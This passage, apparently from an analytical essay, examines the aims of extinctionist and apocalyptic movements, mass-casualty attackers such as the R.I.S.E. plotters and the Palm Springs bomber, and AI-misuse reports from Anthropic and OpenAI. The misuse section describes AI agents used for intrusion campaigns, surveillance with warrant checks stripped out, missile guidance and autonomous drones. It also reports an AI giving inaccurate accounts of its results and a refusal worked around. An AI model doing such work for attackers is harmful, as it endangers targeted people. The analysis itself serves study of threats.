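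Efilists have another reason for restraint. If a plague killed every human and nothing else, wild animals would go on suffering for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody would be left to develop a way to end all life. A consistent efilist should therefore want people to survive for now. But believers do not always act consistently. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 held views of this kind.

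### Saving the Earth from people

Torres uses a thought experiment to explain how an environmentalist could come to want human extinction. If a species of cockroach were wiping out much of the planet's wildlife, people would exterminate it. The species responsible is *Homo sapiens*, so someone who thinks humans are worth no more than any other creature might want the same done to them. Very few environmentalists go that far, and those who want humanity gone disagree about how it should happen.

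Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American teacher Les Knight started in 1991, stop having children. Their motto is "May we live long and die out", and as Torres notes, they reject violence and coercion. Even if everyone on Earth joined tomorrow, extinction would take about a century. It would not happen if one healthy community kept having children, so their insistence on consent protects humanity about as well as any selfish motive could.

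The Church of Euthanasia, which the artist and musician Chris Korda founded in Boston in 1992, had a single commandment, against having children. Its members became notorious for the slogan "Save the planet, kill yourself." Much of this was satire and performance meant to shock, and the church did not approve of killing anyone against their will.

A few texts published in the 1990s under the name Gaia Liberation Front call for the death of every human, presumably including the writers, on the grounds that people can't be trusted with the planet. Of the movements described here, it comes closest to a complete omnicidal doctrine. But its statement of purpose is subtitled *A Modest Proposal*, after Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies, and no known attack followed from it. Readers can't tell how serious the writers were, and someone could sincerely adopt the argument even if the writers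 were joking.

Pentti Linkola, a Finnish fisherman and writer who died in 2020, wanted humanity to survive, but with far fewer people. He wanted an authoritarian government to reduce the population drastically so that the rest of nature, and the people who remained, could live. In a 1994 newspaper interview, he said he would press a button that killed him if it meant that millions of other people would die too.

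Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial society rather than its population. His stated goal was a revolution, possibly violent, against "the economic and technological basis of the present society". Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button to bring down civilization and accepted the resulting deaths, though he did not seek them. He would have had good reason to avoid a weapon that destroyed the natural world, because he hoped people would return to it.

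Mass sterilisation without consent would fall between the voluntary doctrines and the violent ones, because it would be forced on people but kill nobody. Torres suspects that James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010 and demanded an end to human births, would have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. People who think of omnicide only as killing would overlook someone with that aim.

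### Religions that expect the end of the world

Most apocalyptic believers expect somebody to be saved. According to Torres, followers of Islamic State in 2016 expected Muslims to defeat the armies of "Rome", meaning the West, near the Syrian town of Dabiq. Some of the victors would then conquer Istanbul, the Antichrist would appear and Jesus would return. God would send those who rejected Islam to hell, and the faithful would win. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, predicted a third world war that only people with "great karma" or the sect's protection would survive. In the United States, adherents of Christian Identity believe they must purify the world through violence before Jesus returns, which assumes that the world will still exist when he does.

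Other groups have wanted only their own deaths. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves because they believed they would board a spacecraft travelling behind a comet. They thought the Earth was about to be "recycled", but they did not try to hasten this or kill anyone else. Torres found no notable group that taught that its members must destroy the whole world and themselves with it, but warned that one could emerge because the two ideas already exist separately.

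Believers also adjust their prophecies when events contradict them. Turkish-backed rebels took Dabiq in October 2016, and Islamic State gave up the town with little resistance and went on fighting elsewhere. The scholar of religion Justin Meggitt has argued that this makes "apocalyptic terrorism" a misleading category. Members of the same group may disagree about the end times, and leaders may emphasise them when they need recruits and play them down otherwise. A group's official prophecy is therefore an unreliable guide to what its commanders would do with a powerful weapon.

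A belief in an afterlife matters more for the self-interest argument than the details of any prophecy, because it can remove the fear of one's own death. The president in the earlier example valued winning at 1, backing down at 0.8 and dying in the disaster at 0, so he would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of disaster to win. If he thought that dying in a holy war led to a pleasant afterlife worth 0.5, he would accept up to a 40 per cent risk. If he valued martyrdom at 0.8 or more, he would accept any risk. He may also worry less about other people's deaths if he believes that the innocent will go to paradise and the guilty deserve to die.

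The same belief can make people more cautious. Most religions that promise an afterlife also threaten to punish murderers in it. If the president expects hell for starting an unjust war and values it at −1, he will accept at most a 10 per cent risk. Surveys suggest that apocalyptic belief on its own rarely leads to violence. Torres cites Pew Research Center polls in which 41 per cent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and 83 per cent of Afghans expected the Mahdi, the Islamic redeemer, in their lifetime. Together they are well over 100 million people, nearly all of whom have never attacked anyone. The dangerous belief is the much narrower one that God wants the believer to bring about the end by killing.

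### Accelerationists and "nihilistic violent extremism"

Accelerationists want to speed up society's collapse through violence. In spring 2025 the FBI began using a broader label, "nihilistic violent extremism", in court documents. It covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that derive mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to bring about its collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. Read literally, the definition describes an attack on society, not on the human species.

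Clifford (2026), a threat analyst at the intelligence company Recorded Future, argues in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* that the label is contradictory. A nihilist believes that nothing has value or purpose, whereas an extremist, by the government's definition, pursues a goal. Clifford thinks the FBI has combined very different groups because their members use the same online spaces.

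Some of these groups are neo-Nazi accelerationists. Clifford puts No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult in this category because their manifestos call for the collapse of civilization as a way to reach a white supremacist society. Although they call themselves "misanthropic", they still expect a future with people in it. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* describes one of the early cases under the new label, in which the authorities alleged that a 17-year-old who wanted to "Accelerate the Collapse" was also trying to "save the white race".

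Members of the network known as 764 befriend children online and then blackmail them into harming themselves or producing sexual images. Clifford finds little evidence that they want to change or destroy society. They seem to want sexual gratification, a thrill from violence and a reputation among other members. The desire for a reputation gives them no reason to want everyone dead, because a reputation needs an audience, but it hardly limits their cruelty. Clifford adds that some now boast about being a terrorist threat on a par with al-Qaeda, so being called terrorists may itself be a reward.

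Researchers disagree about whether No Lives Matter has an ideology. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British-based organisation that studies extremism, defines nihilistic violence as violence that lacks an ideological motive and comes from a misanthropic outlook. In ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), "subcultures of nihilistic violence" are a separate category from extremist ideologies, and elsewhere ISD includes No Lives Matter among them. Clifford thinks the group has a clear ideology. The FBI's definition requires a political, social or religious goal, while ISD's excludes ideological motives. An article in Just Security criticises the official definition on similar grounds and describes most perpetrators as wanting to harm a certain number of people or to become notorious.

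Someone with no goal beyond killing has less reason to stop than someone who expects to rule what is left. But wanting to kill as many people as possible differs from wanting to kill everyone. A person who wants to outdo earlier killers may be satisfied with a record, and may want somebody left to remember it. That restraint would do little to limit the deaths if the weapon could kill far more people than the record required.

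### Four different aims

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts dangerous people by what they want to bring about: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a worldwide or apocalyptic war, or causing human extinction. These aims can overlap, but many people have only one of them as their ultimate goal. Torres argues that aims are largely independent of motives. The ecological writers support this, because a shared wish to protect nature led the Gaia Liberation Front to advocate human extinction, Linkola to advocate mass death and Kaczynski to advocate the end of industry. Investigators therefore could not infer from an attacker's environmentalism how much damage the attacker wanted to do.

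The table records what each doctrine involves and which of the four aims fits it best. The fit is approximate in several cases.

| Doctrine or movement | Who should die | Does the believer expect to survive? | Is violence allowed? | Closest aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benatar's antinatalism | Nobody early | Yes, for a natural lifetime | No | Extinction, by having no children |
| Efilism | All life that can suffer | No | By pressing the button; otherwise disputed | Extinction |
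| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | Nobody early | Yes, for a natural lifetime | No | Extinction, by having no children |
| Church of Euthanasia | Only volunteers | Up to the believer | Not against the unwilling | Extinction, by consent |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Everyone | No | Yes | Extinction |
| Linkola | Most people | Not necessarily | Yes | Killing a large part of humanity |
| Kaczynski | Nobody as such, but deaths are acceptable | Yes | Yes | Destroying civilization |
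| Islamic State | Enemies of the faith | Some do; martyrs expect paradise | Yes | Apocalyptic war |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Most outsiders | Yes | Yes | Apocalyptic war |
| Heaven's Gate | Members only | Only in a new form | Not against others | None |
| Neo-Nazi accelerationists | Ethnic and political enemies | Yes | Yes | Destroying civilization |

People who want to live can sincerely aim to destroy civilization, because they picture a life after it. Kaczynski had lived in a cabin in Montana for years and thought people would be freer without industry. The accelerationists expect to come out on top, much like high scorers in the Need for Chaos surveys. People who want an apocalyptic war likewise nearly always believe that God, karma or their own preparations will protect them. Step 2 of the self-interest argument holds for all these people, yet they all want something that could be an existential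 catastrophe.

Apocalyptic sects that expect to survive may also be wrong. A ruler who underestimates the chance of catastrophe might revise his estimate if a scientist showed him better data, but a sect that expects divine protection has no reason to, because it believes the weapon can't hurt the people who matter. Such a group could use a weapon that would kill everyone, even though it wants some people to survive.

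### Whether these ideas are spreading

The best recent figures are for nihilistic violence in the United States. In September 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations open and that "a large chunk" involved nihilistic extremism (Phillips, 2025, *FBI’s Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*). In November 2026 his deputy, Christopher Raia, told a House committee that the FBI had more than 1,474 nihilistic extremism cases pending. IANS's *US* (2026) puts the increase this year at about 85 per cent, which would mean there were roughly 800 at the start of the year. According to the FBI, arrests had already risen by nearly 500 per cent in 2025 (Washington Examiner, *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year*), and most of those cases involved 764.

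These figures count investigations and arrests, which can rise even if the number of people who hate society does not. The category is less than two years old, and the FBI has since set up a dedicated unit to look for such cases. Agents may also be applying the new label to cases they would once have recorded differently. The journalist Klippenstein, in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, argues that the administration adopted the term to draw attention away from far-right violence. If so, the count of nihilist cases would be too high and the count of far-right cases too low. The FBI cautions that some people in these networks want sex, status or company and have no extremist motive. Many of the 1,474 cases could therefore be child abuse investigations that have nothing to do with ending society.

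ISD's count of attacks and plots is a useful check because it doesn't depend on how many cases the FBI opens. Nihilistic subcultures accounted for 16 incidents in 2025, or 22 per cent, more than any other identifiable group. Supporters of Islamic State came next with 6. The motive was unknown or unclear in about half the incidents, so the true share could be quite different. Sixteen is also a small number for a country of more than 330 million people, and a single year can't establish a trend.

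In 2016 Torres predicted that climate change and the loss of species would produce more ecological and apocalyptic terrorism, partly because people turn to cosmic explanations when a crisis threatens their identity and ordinary politics can't solve it. The growth the FBI reports is mostly among teenagers and young men who compete online for attention, rather than in ecological or apocalyptic terrorism. The prediction covered several decades, so it could still come true.

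There is not even a comparable series of case numbers for antinatalism. The early surveys used improvised questions, so a higher score in a new survey might reflect better wording rather than a change of opinion. Repeating one tested questionnaire every few years would show whether more people think it wrong to have children, but not how many of them had gone on to approve of killing, which Benatar and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement reject.

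## What attackers who aimed at mass death tried to achieve

A few people have tried to cause mass death. Six cases from the past half-century show how much such attackers' thinking can differ. For each case, this section covers what the attackers said they wanted, how many people they meant to kill, who was supposed to survive, whether they expected to live, and why they didn't do more damage. All six cases are unusual, and people who gave up early or never got caught are missing from the record. The cases therefore show what attackers can want, but not how many people want it.

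### Two students who planned to restart humanity

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) collects more than 270 alleged twentieth-century cases in which criminals, terrorists or government agents used, sought or threatened to use germs and toxins. Perhaps none of the plotters had a larger aim than Steven Pera, 18, and Allen Schwandner, 19, students at Chicago City College who founded the group R.I.S.E. in November 1971.

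*The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a case study describing a six-page manifesto that Schwandner kept in his apartment. Schwandner thought people were destroying themselves and the planet, and that nature could survive only if humanity died out, except for a small group who would live in harmony with it. He planned for eight couples to survive and repopulate the Earth. A police informant remembered that the "S" in R.I.S.E stood for "Society" and the "E" for "Extermination".

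Pera was studying biology and volunteered in a hospital laboratory until staff found that he was growing cultures of his own and made him leave. The pair meant to spread several diseases, partly through city water supplies. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) reports that they first planned to target the whole world but later narrowed the target to five states around Chicago.

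By January 1972 Pera and Schwandner's group had seven or eight members. Two recruits, who had received injections meant to protect them from typhoid, learned what the others were planning and went to the police. Officers arrested Pera and Schwandner two days later and believed an attack on Chicago's water was only days away. Tests apparently confirmed that the two had typhoid bacteria, but not the botulinum toxin investigators had feared.

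Accounts of their motive differ. The state's attorney, Edward Hanrahan, called R.I.S.E. a white racist organisation that hoped to found a "new master race". Tucker describes a mix of ecological ideas and 1960s drug culture, which fits the manifesto better. Hanrahan was speaking just after the arrests and may have read racism into the plan to repopulate the world, though the group could have had both motives.

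Both men fled to Cuba while on bail. A Cuban court gave Schwandner six years in prison for "counterrevolutionary activities", and Carus could not find out what happened to him. Pera came home in late 1974, gave himself up and received five years' probation under a plea agreement.

Pera and Schwandner's plan for survivors helped to undo the plot. They needed fourteen recruits, had to protect them in advance, and so had to tell them something. If they had wanted everyone dead, including themselves, they would have needed no recruits. Their wish for company therefore limited the damage, but only because the people they chose had a conscience.

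Strictly speaking, their aim meets step 2 of the self-interest argument, because it required other people to be alive. But it would have protected nobody outside the group, and sixteen people in an empty world might well have died out, so in practice their aim differed little from extinction.

The attackers who planned to put typhoid in Chicago's water had little chance of causing mass death, because the city treated its water to kill germs and doctors could treat typhoid with antibiotics. Carus doubts that groups relying on their own technology could easily cause mass casualties, and thinks their first attacks would probably be small.

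### The Palm Springs bombing

On Saturday 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him, injured four other people and left debris across 250 yards (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The clinic was closed, and no embryos were damaged (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*).

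Bartkus's motive was a "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025), which summarises a court affidavit. In an online recording that the authorities had not yet confirmed was his, the speaker said "I'm angry that I exist" and complained that nobody had asked his consent, the Long Beach Post reported. Bartkus also seems to have been grieving. KTLA reported that the alleged manifesto mentioned the recent shooting of his best friend, and an agreement that if one of them died, the other would probably follow.

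The stated aim went far beyond one clinic. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, quoted a passage from the manifesto saying that once efilism had won, its followers could "begin the process of sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". If Bartkus wrote this, he came close to combining a wish to die with a wish for nobody to be left, which Torres looked for and did not find in any notable group. But he expected to win people over first. The attack looks more like publicity than an attempt to kill as many people as possible. He tried to livestream it, according to PBS, and the manifesto told readers to download the recording. It is unclear whether he knew the clinic would be closed.

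On 1 June, an FBI official told NBC Palm Springs (2025) that the evidence confirmed Bartkus had acted alone and that it was unclear whether he had meant to die. But three days later, the Justice Department called the bombing a suicide attack and announced charges against Daniel Park, 32, of Washington state. The two men had met in online forums through their shared opposition to procreation. Prosecutors alleged that Park sent Bartkus chemicals for explosives, spent two weeks at his house early in 2025 running experiments with him in the garage, and paid for another shipment days before the bombing. Park flew to Europe four days after the attack, and Polish authorities detained him. He died in federal custody weeks after being charged (Straight Arrow News, *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*), so the case never went to trial.

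In the only sentence about AI in its announcement, the Justice Department said that records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions three days before Park arrived. The announcement does not name the application or describe its answers. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists a CNBC headline with a stronger claim, that the suspects used the program "to help plan attack".

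The AI probably did not give Bartkus the idea. Prosecutors dated Park's first shipments to October 2022, more than two years before the recorded chat. Bartkus's father told KTLA that his son had been fascinated by model rockets and smoke bombs as a teenager, and an FBI report covered by KESQ says he had previously talked of attacking clinics. The public evidence does not show how much the AI improved the bomb. Bartkus had a knowledgeable partner and months to experiment, so he might have managed without it.

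### Four shorter cases

On 1 September 2010, James Lee walked into the Discovery Channel's headquarters with a gun and explosives. He wanted births to stop, and he needed an audience to ask for that. Torres recounts that he wanted television programmes about reversing civilization and described children as future "catastrophic pollution". After several hours of negotiation he aimed his gun at a hostage, and police snipers killed him. He had had hours to kill the hostages, but none of them died.

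The Columbine attackers, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing, which had killed 168 people four years earlier. They had no plan for who should survive, and both killed themselves. Torres thinks the deeper motive was revenge on bullies. But Harris also wrote in his journal, which the local sheriff's office released in 2006, that he wished all mankind would die. The two killed 13 people rather than hundreds because their main bombs failed.

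On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing himself and the 149 other people on board. French investigators found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks earlier and that Lubitz had hidden his illness from the airline. He was not known to be acting for any cause and did not appear to try to hit people on the ground. He seems to have wanted to die and to have given the passengers' lives almost no weight, which would be an L close to zero in the cornered ruler's calculation.

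Aum Shinrikyo's members believed a world war was coming and expected to survive it. The sect also had more practical aims, which Tucker lists as eliminating rivals, stopping a court ruling against it and seizing control of the Japanese government. To govern Japan, it needed a living Japanese population, even if it was willing to kill a great many people first.

| Case | Aim | Who should survive | Did the attackers want to live? | Others killed | Why no more died |
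|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.I.S.E. | Save nature by killing most people | Sixteen members | Yes | 0 | Recruits told the police |
| Palm Springs | An end to all life, according to the alleged manifesto | Nobody in the end | No | 0 | One symbolic target, closed that day |
| James Lee | An end to births | Everyone already alive | Unclear | 0 | He wanted airtime, and police shot him |
| Columbine | A spectacular massacre | No plan | No | 13 | The main bombs failed |
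| Germanwings | His own death, apparently | No plan | No | 149 | He attacked nobody outside the plane |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Power and a prophesied war | Members and the worthy | Yes | At least 20 | Its biological attacks failed |

None of the six both wanted to kill everyone soon and had a workable way to do it. The attacker who killed the most people had the least ambitious aim.

### Would they have pressed the button?

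Torres considers whether an attacker would press a doomsday button if they had one. This test is useful because it separates motive from ability. Torres thinks the Columbine attackers plausibly would have pressed the button.

Torres often changes the motive as well. He asks what would have happened if Harris and Klebold had extended their hatred of their schoolmates to the whole world. He also asks what someone like Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who fell out with his town over zoning, might do with a grudge against civilization. In 2004 Heemeyer drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another, and sympathetic residents say he went out of his way not to injure anyone. A person with a grudge against civilization would be dangerous, but Heemeyer had no such grudge, so his case is no evidence that he would have pressed the button. The inference is stronger for Harris because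 he wrote of a wider hatred in his journal, though an angry page by a teenager may not record a settled intention.

Torres also imagines the Columbine attackers wanting to show others "who's boss". Doing that, like gaining a reputation, requires an audience, so they might have preferred to destroy a city and leave the rest of the world horrified.

Pressing a button takes a second, but a real attack takes weeks or months, during which people quarrel, lose interest, get frightened or scale down their plans, as Pera and Schwandner did. Some people who would press a button in a rage would never finish preparing an attack. An AI that did most of the planning would make a real attack a little more like pressing a button, which would make Torres's question more relevant than it was originally.

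How attackers used the power they already had is better evidence. Lee had hostages and did not shoot them. Carus describes an American neurologist who had enough poison to kill 3,900 people, by an FBI official's estimate. Prosecutors linked the poison to one target, a former supervisor, and the neurologist said he had never intended to use it on anybody. By contrast, Aum tried at least ten times to spread germs, according to Tucker. The Columbine attackers also tried to kill far more people than they did. It is reasonable to think that better weapons would have led to more deaths in these two cases.

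But attackers can hold back for reasons other than conscience. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars to make voters ill and win a county election. They had considered a more dangerous germ but rejected it, according to Carus mainly because they feared a serious outbreak would attract too much attention. If nobody could have traced the weapon, they might have been less careful.

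### How unusual these cases are

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. In a later version that Carus quotes, Jenkins added that most terrorists use the minimum force necessary. The claim fitted groups that hijacked planes to free prisoners or win recognition, since a massacre could drive away supporters. It fitted less well in the 1990s, when the CIA told the Senate that the number of international attacks was falling while casualties were rising. By 2006 Jenkins had revised his view and wrote that many terrorists wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead.

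Even the revised version supports the self-interest argument about extinction, because attackers who want an audience need people left alive to watch. The Palm Springs bombing fits the 1975 version surprisingly well, given that the bomber apparently wanted all life to end.

Most terrorist attacks kill few people, but some kill far more than the average. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, each tenfold rise in the death toll made attacks roughly 25 times rarer. From this pattern, they estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of an attack at least as deadly as 9/11 somewhere in the world over those four decades.

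Extending the same curve much further than the data justify gives about one attack that kills a million people for every 10 million that kill at least ten. At the rate of attacks in those decades, that is about once in 400,000 years. This estimate assumes that attackers keep using guns, bombs and aircraft. A pathogen that spread by itself would not fit the pattern, so the curve can't show how many past attackers would have used one.

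There have also been few known attempts to get such weapons. Carus found 54 alleged cases of terrorists using, threatening to use or showing an interest in biological agents during the twentieth century, and could confirm only 27. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, concludes that few terrorists have considered such agents, fewer have worked seriously on them and fewer still have tried to use them. Two of the seven cases in Tucker's comparison, involving the Weather Underground and the Red Army Faction, probably never happened.

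Some cases must be missing from these counts, because attacks and plots are easy to hide. Investigators took a year to find credible evidence that the Rajneeshees had caused the Oregon outbreak, which a state official had blamed on restaurant workers. Japanese police learned of Aum's biological programme only after the subway attack. Threats are a poor guide to the missing cases. Carus found that people who had biological agents almost never announced it, and that claims to have them were almost always false. His files include many anthrax hoaxes from the late 1990s.

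Airline pilots provide a different kind of base rate, because any of them could kill a planeload of people on any working day. Since 1980, investigators or officials have blamed about half a dozen airliner crashes on a pilot's deliberate act. Some of these findings are disputed, and Egypt, for instance, rejects the American conclusion that a co-pilot brought down EgyptAir flight 990 in 1999. If the world has had an average of about 200,000 airline pilots since 1980 (a rough guess), they have worked about 9 million pilot-years, and the rate is a little under one crash attributed to a deliberate act per million pilot-years.

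That is close to Bostrom's guess that one person in a million would bomb a city, although his figure was not a yearly rate. Airlines screen their pilots and dismiss those they know to be seriously ill, so other groups might attack more often. But they might also attack less often, because making a weapon takes persistence, while a pilot can crash a plane without preparation. Most of the crashes were also suicides in which other people died, which is very different from wanting to kill humanity. Still, one in a million per year is a measured rate, though a rough one, for people who had lethal means within reach.

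### Too little will, or too little means

Death tolls may have been small because most attackers lack the will to kill on a vast scale, or because they lack the means. Better weapons might change little in the first case, but AI could change a great deal in the second.

Carus found ample evidence that some people wanted to inflict mass casualties, and he thinks they were stopped mostly by operational difficulty, not morality. He takes the number of people who considered using germs as a sign of how fragile the moral barriers are. Aum kept trying after repeated failures, which supports his view.

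His figures also support the opposite view. Twenty-seven substantiated terrorist cases in a century is very few, and Carus points out that guns and bombs are enough for anyone who wants to kill one person or even several hundred. Most terrorists wanted no more than that. But these facts are hard to interpret, because people seldom make plans for weapons they could never get. Some of those who used guns might have wanted to kill more people if they had had the means.

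Both explanations are probably right, but about different people. The typical terrorist wants territory, a prisoner's release or a frightened public, and would gain little from a plague. A small minority want to kill as many people as they can, and lack of skill has held them back. An AI that supplied the skill would barely affect the first group but could make the second far more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 of every 1,000 attackers kill ten people each and want no more, while the other ten kill as many as they can. If those ten now kill 100 people each, they cause about a tenth of all the deaths. If better weapons let them kill 10,000 each, with no change in anyone's motives, they cause about nine-tenths.

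A third reason death tolls have stayed small is that some attackers relied on accomplices, any of whom might have second thoughts. Pera and Schwandner needed recruits, and two of them went to the police. An informant exposed the Minnesota Patriots Council, an anti-tax group that obtained a poison in 1991. Bartkus allegedly depended on Park for his materials. An AI that could answer the questions an accomplice used to answer would let more attackers work alone, with nobody near them to object.

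The AI's records could partly replace the informant, but only if someone reads them in time. Bartkus's chat took place almost four months before the bombing. Investigators later cited it in court, but there is no public sign that anyone noticed it before the attack.

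## What people caught misusing AI systems wanted

Prosecutors made Bartkus's chat public after his death, but most known misuse comes to light when a company that runs an AI system notices a suspicious account, closes it and later describes the case in a public report. These reports are fairly direct evidence of motive, because the people in them were asking for help with what they wanted to do, often before doing it.

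The companies describe only a small share of the accounts they close. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found breaking its rules on hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 40 operations of all kinds that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical.

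The table sorts those operations by apparent motive, alongside the eight cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). The OpenAI column uses that report's own headings. Anthropic groups its cases by type of harm, so sorting them by motive takes some judgement. For example, a firm that sells propaganda to politicians appears under political influence, although it works for money.

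| Apparent aim | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 3 | 4, plus 7 AI companies copying Claude |
| Spying and surveillance | 1 | At least 11 |
| Political influence | 4 | 9 |
| Exposing political opponents | 0 | 1 |
| Conventional weapons | 0 | 6 |
| Biological research that could also serve a weapon | 0 | 5 |
| Mass killing as an end in itself | 0 | 0 |

### Profit, spying and propaganda

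An extortionist needs victims who can pay. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some in healthcare and the emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The hackers in the September 2026 report include people linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms. At one energy company, they claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. Someone who wanted to hurt people might have tried to use that control, but these hackers were after data they could sell or hold to ransom.

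A profit motive limits the damage people do with AI, but it doesn't make them treat their victims kindly. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Some users told these characters that they were seriously ill or in acute distress, but the conversations continued as before because the studio earned money from each message.

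The best-known case of state spying with AI is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed the group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It disclosed the campaign in November. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. Claude's reports sometimes listed passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

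The group's method was new, but its aim, espionage, was old and limited. Spies want the organisations they watch to carry on as normal and not notice them. The group took information, and Anthropic did not report any attempt to damage the systems it entered. The same access could be used for sabotage, though, and a data theft in 2025 does not show what the same government would do with such access during a war.

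By September 2026, Anthropic had seen this way of working spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It concluded that these attackers now differ mainly in intent, since AI has given them all similar abilities. In hacking, then, the correlation Amodei describes between motive and ability may already be weakening. More people can now do serious damage, so limiting that damage depends more on their not wanting to cause it.

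Propagandists need an audience, but hardly anyone seems to have read the 70 or so fake news websites that a French advertising agency filled using Claude. The sites were in about 20 languages, and the agency took whichever political side its customers paid for. A Russian speaker working in the Central African Republic was more harmful. This operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

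Some of the people in these reports wanted to frighten particular opponents, which requires living victims and, usually, onlookers. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's February cases as a state-linked harassment effort. In Anthropic's report, a lone French-speaking activist stole data from European political organisations and built a website where anyone could look up people linked to the movement the activist opposed.

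Surveillance is the most worrying category for anyone concerned about lasting tyranny. One consultant, probably working alone, used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. In China, an office that collects intelligence on religious groups once needed several teams of analysts, but now completes thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Unlike the president with the obedient AI, these governments still depend on officers who might refuse orders, but they already need fewer people to watch everyone else. Their officials want to go on ruling the people they watch, so step 2 of the self-interest argument holds for them, but that doesn't protect the people being watched.

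### Weapons and dangerous biology

Three of the six conventional-weapons cases came from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It test-fired one guided rocket, which apparently failed, since within hours the group asked Claude what went wrong. In one of the Russian cases, a team of freelancers was building a swarm of attack drones that could pick human targets and detonate without anyone's approval.

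These people were willing to kill, and some were building weapons that could kill many, but they wanted to kill enemies. The freelancers trained their software to classify what it detected as "enemy" or "friendly" and exempted Russian equipment from attack. A motive like that protects one's own side, but the safety of everyone on the other side depends on the software's accuracy.

Motives are harder to determine in the five biological cases. All involved working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Three concerned viruses, including a strain of bird flu, and two concerned toxins, which do not spread from person to person. Several of the projects could have led to vaccines or painkillers as easily as to weapons. Anthropic withheld names and countries and said it did not assert that anyone intended harm, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using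 Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) also reported. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish evidence of this kind, which would leave nothing earlier to compare it with.

Anthropic still had reasons for concern. One grant proposal for research on making a virus spread more easily came from apparently civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. In another case, a researcher told Claude to describe the toxins only vaguely in official progress reports. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

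Nobody in these cases asked for help with killing large numbers of people. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says people rarely ask a model outright for a biological weapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated, because a careful person would present the work as medicine. The person typing also may not know the work's purpose. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. In a programme like that, the person whose motive matters is an official who never uses the chatbot.

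The scientists might also be what they appear to be. In that case the danger comes from accidents, which Anthropic mentions as a risk of the bird flu work. Torres distinguishes terror from error, and an accident would be error. A researcher who wants only a publication and a long career can still let a dangerous virus escape.

### People who asked a chatbot before killing

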